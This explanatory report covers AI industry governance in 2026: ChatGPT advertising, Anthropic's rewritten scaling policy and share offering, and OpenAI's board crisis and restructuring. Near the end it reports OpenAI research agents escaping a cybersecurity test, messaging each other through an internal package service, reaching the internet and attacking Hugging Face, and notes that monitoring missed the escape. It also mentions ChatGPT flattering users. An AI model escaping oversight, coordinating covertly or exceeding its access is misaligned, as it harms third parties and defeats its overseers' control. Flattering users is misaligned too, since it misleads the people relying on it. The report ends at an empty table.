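The first ad format consisted of a headline, a short description, an image and a link, according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the business. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* examined an early version, which answered questions, recommended products and collected sales leads.

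OpenAI announced picture advertisements for ChatGPT on 5 October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). They appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to make an image, whereas earlier advertisements appeared at the end of an answer. They are labelled and kept separate from the user's image. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that they were live by 10 November.

The same announcement contained the new wording on sensitive contexts and promoted results from WeightWatchers, a weight-loss company, and Dose, a wellness brand (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Neither example proves that OpenAI broke its rule about health, because an advertisement for a diet plan could have appeared beside a recipe. But OpenAI itself decides whether a conversation about losing ten kilos is about food or health.

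The promise about time spent does not stop OpenAI from pursuing daily users. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said in June that she wanted the advertising business judged by usefulness, according to AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes*. Advertisers mostly pay for clicks and purchases, so a long, aimless chat may earn OpenAI nothing, but a user who comes back every day with something to buy is valuable. OpenAI had set a target for daily users in its "Code Orange" memo of October 2025.

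OpenAI has built better tools for measuring sales than any it has published for measuring harm. In October it said it was working with three measurement firms on geographic experiments, which typically show advertisements in some areas but not others and compare sales. One firm reported a statistically significant rise in sales for Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI selected these success stories, but the method is sound.

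In March, OpenAI said that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismissed the advertisements. In August, it said that its measures of trust and experience had remained strong. It gave no figures with either statement, and a low dismissal rate could mean that people ignore the advertisements. OpenAI could test the effect on trust the way its advertisers test the effect on sales, by withholding advertisements from a random group of free users for a year.

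### Whether people notice

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static advertisements, which appear separately from a chatbot's answer, from generative ones, in which sponsored material shapes the answer itself. For example, if someone asks for the best running shoes under $100, a new shoe company might pay for the chatbot to discuss its product among the established brands. Wu and Bao think regulators would struggle with generative advertisements because the text differs for every user and a misleading answer may be impossible to reproduce.

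In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertisements, labelled advertisements or unlabelled advertisements written into its answers. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the practice, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

Labelling advertisements has a drawback for the company. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people asked an AI for a product. They trusted the AI less when told that the product was an advertisement, because the AI seemed less neutral. The paper also cites a survey by Zappi in which some users of AI assistants said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

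ChatGPT's advertisements are mostly static, so Tang's results do not show that its users are being fooled. They do show that OpenAI could gain by breaking its promise, because an honest label reduces trust, while a hidden advertisement may go unnoticed and even improve an answer's ratings. User ratings, which OpenAI relied on too heavily in the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, would therefore be a poor safeguard against hidden advertising. Sponsored Agents are closer to generative advertisements because they write new text for each customer, though users know that they have clicked on an advertisement.

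### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the week the test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. She did not think advertising was unethical, and she expected the first version to follow the principles. But she worried about later versions, because OpenAI was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

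Her argument depends on what people tell ChatGPT. They have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. A company that sells advertising alongside those conversations has a growing reason to use them, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it does. Her precedent is Facebook, which stopped letting users vote on policy changes and, according to the Federal Trade Commission, made private information public while promising people more control over their data.

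Events over the next ten months partly supported her. OpenAI widened its targeting, formats and measurement, and its advertising became more dependent on data about individuals. But it did most of this without overriding its principles, which had left room for it. In its January announcement, OpenAI had even predicted that users would be able to ask questions about an advertisement. There is no public evidence that it has broken its most important promise, to keep advertising out of the answers. Ten months is also a short time in which to judge a business that still earns so little compared with its target.

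Hitzig also suggested that the erosion had already begun, citing reports that OpenAI was optimising for daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. This weakens the case against advertising in particular, because ChatGPT's worst episode of flattery came before OpenAI sold advertisements. Advertising therefore strengthens an incentive that OpenAI already had.

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for access. Free and cheap plans need expensive computers, and without advertising the company would have to charge more people or give them less. Ji and colleagues examined this argument with a mathematical model of a single company that sets its own prices, quality and amount of advertising. In the model, advertising can pay for a useful service for people who would get nothing under subscriptions alone. Some of them are better off, but people on the ad-free plan are worse off, because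 advertising makes the cheaper plans less attractive and so lets the company charge more for the ad-free one. A moderate cap on advertising can be best for consumers overall, because it preserves some of the revenue and limits the annoyance.

OpenAI has rivals, so it has less freedom to raise prices than the company in the model. Its argument that advertising pays for free access is also more of a forecast than a description. ChatGPT reached roughly 800 million weekly users before it carried any advertisements, and $1 billion a year in advertising revenue would cover only about a ninth of the estimated computing costs of 2025. For now, subscribers, business customers and investors pay for most free use. Advertising revenue of $100 billion a year would strengthen both OpenAI's argument and Hitzig's, because it would pay for much more free use but make it very hard for OpenAI to turn down anything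 that raised advertising revenue.

Hitzig called the choice between advertising and excluding people who can't pay a false one, and proposed three alternatives. One is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI to replace valuable labour would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas, which works because the government makes every carrier contribute. An AI company that added a surcharge alone would lose customers to cheaper rivals, so the proposal probably needs a law.

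Her second proposal accepts advertising but puts it under a board of independent experts and user representatives. The board would have binding power over which conversations the company could use for targeting, what counted as an important policy change and what users were told. She cites German companies, where workers can hold up to half the seats on supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, though she acknowledges doubts about how effective Meta's board is. A board for ChatGPT would need authority over the advertising system itself, whereas Meta's board has no control over ranking.

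Hitzig would also let a trust or cooperative control users' data, with a legal duty to act in the users' interests. Her model is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records. Users could not approve each advertisement that way, because ChatGPT picks one in the time it takes to answer. A trust could instead set standing rules, such as a ban on using past conversations about illness to choose advertisements. OpenAI would still need to process those conversations to run the chatbot, so the trust would also need the power to inspect what the company did with them.

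### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, promised in early February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertisements, and mocked advertising in chatbots in a Super Bowl commercial. Altman replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. Anthropic's promise covered sponsored links beside conversations as well as advertisers' influence on answers, so it is easier to check than OpenAI's. Anthropic also said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. Like OpenAI's principles, the pledge is therefore voluntary, and the company can withdraw it.

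The pledge also cost Anthropic less revenue than it would have cost OpenAI. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, and Hitzig noted that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. Anthropic has advertised the promise, so breaking it would be embarrassing, which gives the company some reason to keep it.

Google earns most of its revenue from advertising but has moved more slowly with its chatbot, Gemini. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said there were no plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, but made no promise about the future. Google was already placing advertisements around AI-written answers in its search engine, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* describes the company as experimenting with advertising in chatbots. Google can afford to wait because it earns enough from search, and it will have plenty of experience in selling advertisements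 if its plans change.

### Promises that OpenAI can rewrite

OpenAI's principles have some legal force even though no law required them. If OpenAI secretly sold places in ChatGPT's answers while promising not to, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceiving consumers, as it did Facebook. The law gives consumers much less protection when a company announces a new policy and follows it, and OpenAI could drop the limits that applied only to the test without a new policy.

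Enforcing the principles also depends on somebody noticing a breach. Outsiders can study who sees advertisements, as *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) does. They could also test for bias in the answers by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting how often an advertiser's brand appeared. If the brand appeared in 20% of answers without advertising and 22% with it, they would need about 6,500 answers from each kind of account for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university could afford to collect that many. But the test would miss the bias if OpenAI had trained one model to favour advertisers and used it for both kinds of account.

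Only someone with access to OpenAI's training data and internal decisions could rule that out. A court order requires Meta to give its auditor similar access. OpenAI could voluntarily appoint an auditor for ChatGPT's answers, and promise users in a contract not to weaken the principles without their consent. Either step would make the principles harder to abandon when advertising revenue falls short of its target.

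## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic made its most ambitious voluntary commitment, promising to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company. Such a framework is a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace of development.

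The policy covers only catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the company that built it. Unlike scams or Grok's images, these risks have no victims to count, so the evidence of harm consists of tests and forecasts.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Each rule in the policy set a capability threshold, such as the ability to help create dangerous weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic needed once a model reached it. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could help create such weapons needed ASL-3, which includes software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If ASL-3 was not ready, Anthropic had to wait.

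The promise had an exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many people believed that the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

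When Anthropic announced the 2026 rewrite of its policy, it credited the old rules with forcing it to develop better software for blocking weapons requests (Anthropic, 2026). It had put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, but that month it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk.

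Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy page that it broke some of its own rules in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were small lapses, and Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

The thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. When the evidence is this poor, a rule that requires proof of safety can stop almost everything, as with rare harms in an A/B test.

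Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

### What changed in 2026

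Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) rewrote the whole document, and the company has revised it four times since. The latest revision is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Delay promised in two situations, both dependent on competitors | Same two, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
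| Future safeguards | ASL-3 in detail, with stricter levels to follow | ASL-3 stays; stricter measures become recommendations for the whole industry | Same |
| Threshold for AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI |
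| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, covering public models and the riskiest internal ones | Same, and Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |
| External review | Some advice from outside experts | Required if a model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out important information | Also required if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |
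| Staff who see the full report | No such report | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 people |

The stricter measures include security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic still recommends this for the most capable models, but says it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safeguards before going ahead. Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to copy a rival's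 better safeguard if it costs no more, but this promise does not require any delay.

This leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. The old policy required Anthropic to pause in that situation unless it invoked its exception, while the new one lets the company decide.

In exchange, Anthropic has to explain itself more fully. A risk report must assess the danger that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals would create similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. External reviewers can read almost everything and publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a model. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals, which it sets itself, and it judges its own progress.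 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its weapons safeguards, nearly three months early.

### Why a lone pause looks costly

Anthropic's argument is an example of race pressure. Suppose that two developers must each decide whether to pause or race. Each outcome has a score that counts everything a developer cares about, including safety. The first number in each cell is the score of developer A, and the second is B's:

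| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

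Now suppose a developer who races alone scores only 2, perhaps because a government fines it or customers leave. If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, scoring 3 instead of 2. But if B races, A should still race. Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is more than one half.

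A promise to pause if the other developer does therefore gives little assurance unless each can check on the other. In the original game, B could promise to pause, race in secret and score 4. Suppose A would start racing as soon as it caught B, cutting B's score to 1. If A has a chance *q* of catching B, cheating gives B an average score of 4 − 3*q*, which is worse than the 3 for honest pausing only if *q* is more than one third. The chance would have to be higher if B could build up a useful lead before A caught it.

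Anthropic's promises about competitors require clear or strong evidence about rivals' models and safeguards, and the company admits that it will often have to rely on its own judgement. Rivals keep much of this information secret, as Anthropic does when it redacts its reports. Without independent inspection, it may never be clear that either situation requiring Anthropic to delay has arisen.

The argument also depends heavily on the score of 0 for pausing alone. If a lone pause alarmed governments enough to regulate everyone, it might score 1.5, and pausing would then be the better reply to a rival that races. Williams and Freund think a pause could have had some of this effect, because it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic expects the opposite, that a company that paused alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. No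 leading company has paused long enough to test either prediction.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic gave other reasons for withdrawing the promise besides its rivals. It said governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and its test results were too uncertain to support a strong case for government action. It also thought one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

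Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. Staff would be tempted not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could trigger a pause. Meta's researchers faced a similar problem when their findings threatened the company's growth. Removing the pause weakens the temptation but also makes the declaration less important.

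Williams and Freund were critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a report and justifying the release anyway would cause less outcry than breaking a promise. Eleven other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had adopted safety frameworks since 2023, and some might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic could also have made more modest promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff. And if only regulation could solve the problem, they argued, the company should have been campaigning harder for it.

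On balance they came to support the rewrite, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred honesty about the limits over a promise it would not keep. The old promise had still been useful, since it pushed Anthropic to build ASL-3, which the company could do at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic chose to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels", where keeping the promise might have been very expensive. The voluntary commitment worked while it was affordable, but Anthropic itself decided when it had become too expensive.

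Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes his company can influence rivals without binding itself to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

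The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this concedes too much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is good evidence for Amodei's side, but it does not show that rivals would copy a pause, because a company gives up far less by copying a document than by delaying a model.

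### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the share offering

Anthropic has an unusual structure that is supposed to protect its mission from commercial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This allows them to give up profit for safety but does not specify when they should.

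The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its special shares allow it to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has also had the power to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. It does not decide whether to train or release a model, which is normally up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The board must approve changes to the policy but only has to consult the Trust about them.

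In practice, the Trust has not always had its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October 2026. The Trust controlled four of the seven seats but had filled only three. Shareholders had elected the other three directors: Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and one representative of the investors. If the two groups had disagreed, Amodei would have had the deciding vote as chief executive.

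Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. Investors bought about $81 billion of them, in what the Associated Press reported was the largest such offering on record. Anthropic's *S-1*, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares, describes the main changes to control. The Trust keeps its right to choose most of the board. A new share, held by a company owned by the seven founders, has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees receive another class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters.

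Public shareholders therefore cannot vote the founders out to make the company put growth first, just as Meta's shareholders cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can resist outside investors but not the founders and employees acting together, many of whom own shares that a long pause might make less valuable.

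### Race pressure and revenue pressure

Anthropic says it withdrew its promise to pause because of its rivals. A critic might suspect that it also wanted the revenue from new models. The motive matters because an agreement between companies could relieve the pressure to race, but a company with large bills would still need revenue even if all its rivals paused.

The best evidence that pressure from rivals led Anthropic to withdraw its promise is the new policy, in which Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead or its rivals are equally careful. A company that cared only about revenue would have no reason to make either promise. But Anthropic has never had to keep these promises, and fear of being overtaken is a more respectable reason to give than a need for money. The public has not seen internal emails about the policy change like those that lawsuits forced Google and Meta to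 release.

According to Mowshowitz, the October filing showed that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it was in no immediate danger of running out of money. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times the money it had, so it will need its sales to keep growing for years. In the Roadmap section of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with its "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

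Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the filing warns the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Falling behind in research would then also mean losing customers, which makes the two pressures nearly impossible to separate in this part of the business.

Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution over commercial advantage. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not.

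Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic's past conduct is also favourable. He resigned in September 2026 over concerns about AI safety, but said that the company had not yet cut corners. His statement carries some weight because a departing critic has little reason to flatter his former employer. However, it covers only what he could see, and it does not show what Anthropic will do under more pressure. His worry was evidently about the future, as Zoë Hitzig's was when she left OpenAI over advertising.

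On the day the shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. More than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

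### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

Nine days before the shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the statement appeared in an amended filing, and Anthropic did not announce it separately. Anthropic based the statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold.

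The threshold requires AI to progress about twice as fast as normal. If a normal year's improvements were worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be worth an 81-fold increase. In August, Anthropic's public risk report gave the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used figures in the full version to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration, though most of its researchers involved doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. External review worked well here because ordinary readers could not have made that calculation. They still cannot check the November decision, which depends on forecasts that Anthropic has partly withheld.

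The old policy also had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, at which Anthropic would have had to pause unless it had adequate safeguards ready or used its exception. Instead of a pause, the current policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of how the company develops AI, tests of whether its models behave as intended, and further reports.

Even so, on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the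 company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, and had argued since September that governments and companies should slow it down together.

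Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the decision, whereas Facebook's had plunged when it warned of slower growth in 2018. That weakens the claim that shareholders will not tolerate caution, but one morning's trading is poor evidence. Some investors may have been reacting to rumours, which had spread over the previous weekend, that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption. A six-week delay also costs much less than an indefinite pause.

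The delay shows that Anthropic will hold back without a binding promise, even while its rivals carry on. The company alone decides when the delay ends. Amodei said he might extend it if progress on safety was not good enough by January, and that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to help improve its successors. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy, so it had not yet written either step into its rules.

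## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its 2026 training pauses

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money.

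Returns for investors in OpenAI's for-profit company were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Someone who invested $10 million could collect at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors did not choose the directors, whose duty was to the mission. OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit and that they should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

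The cap on investors' returns did little to reduce pressure for growth. An investor whose stake had grown fivefold was still far below the cap, and so wanted further growth as much as an investor in any other start-up. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was a stronger check.

### Five days in November 2023

The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did.

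Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow him unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

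The employees' threat to quit decided the outcome, and Microsoft made it credible by offering them all jobs. If they had left, the directors would have had legal control of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere. The other investors had less power, though the planned share sale gave many employees a financial reason to want Altman back. The directors also weakened their position by never explaining their decision in detail, even to staff.

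The crisis is clearer evidence of who controlled OpenAI than of how careful the company was. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for part of that week, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, the directors could not judge the company's caution because they could not rely on what its chief executive told them.

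### Leike's resignation and shorter tests

Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported that OpenAI never supplied the promised share.

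Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that it would delay releases if it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival, but he had criticised OpenAI at some personal risk, because its exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped that term after the press reported it.

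In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week for a newer model, o3. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster and that its approach struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can explain some of the difference, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only after two months of testing.

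Days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which covers safety. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to competitive pressure to release models quickly.

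OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. OpenAI was more open about this exception than Anthropic, which had put a similar one in a footnote six months earlier.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If criminals can already use a rival's model to help with an attack, OpenAI can argue that its own model adds little risk. A third company could make the same argument, and safeguards across the industry could weaken without any company admitting that it had made much difference.

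The revised framework also contained a rule that became burdensome in 2026. Once a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves the decision to the company's leaders, who can accept or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees the leaders.

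### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

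The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic:

| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
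| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board ran it | The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Directors' duty | The mission came before profit | They balance profit and mission, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Power to stop a release | The nonprofit's board | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

The attorneys general made several of these protections conditions of their consent. They also required that the committee's chair stay off the company's board, that within a year the foundation have at least two directors who do not serve on that board, and that OpenAI notify them of major changes to its governance.

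The committee's power may be easier to use than the power the board tried to use in 2023, because employees are less likely to revolt over a delayed model than over the loss of their chief executive. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first. The foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth, too. A 10% fall in the company's value would have cost it $13 billion it could have spent on charity.

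Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying the nonprofit mission. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in 2025. The verdict left the two attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce the nonprofit's obligations, but it does not show that the foundation restrains the company.

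### The Hugging Face attack and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Copies of the model, working as separate agents, left one another messages in a service that OpenAI's staff used to fetch software packages. The agents also reached the internet through this service.

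The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape and learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. As with Grok's images, the cause of the harm is not in doubt, since OpenAI itself says its models carried out the attack, which damaged another company.

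OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that the monitoring system it had before the attack concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work and did not cover every run that used tools. The company has since extended the monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power that monitored models use. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less work with these models. The earlier, narrower monitoring avoided much of this extra computing.

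The August announcement also revealed that OpenAI had paused some of its training. It was one of four stoppages that the company disclosed between July and September:

| Disclosed | What OpenAI stopped | What came first | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
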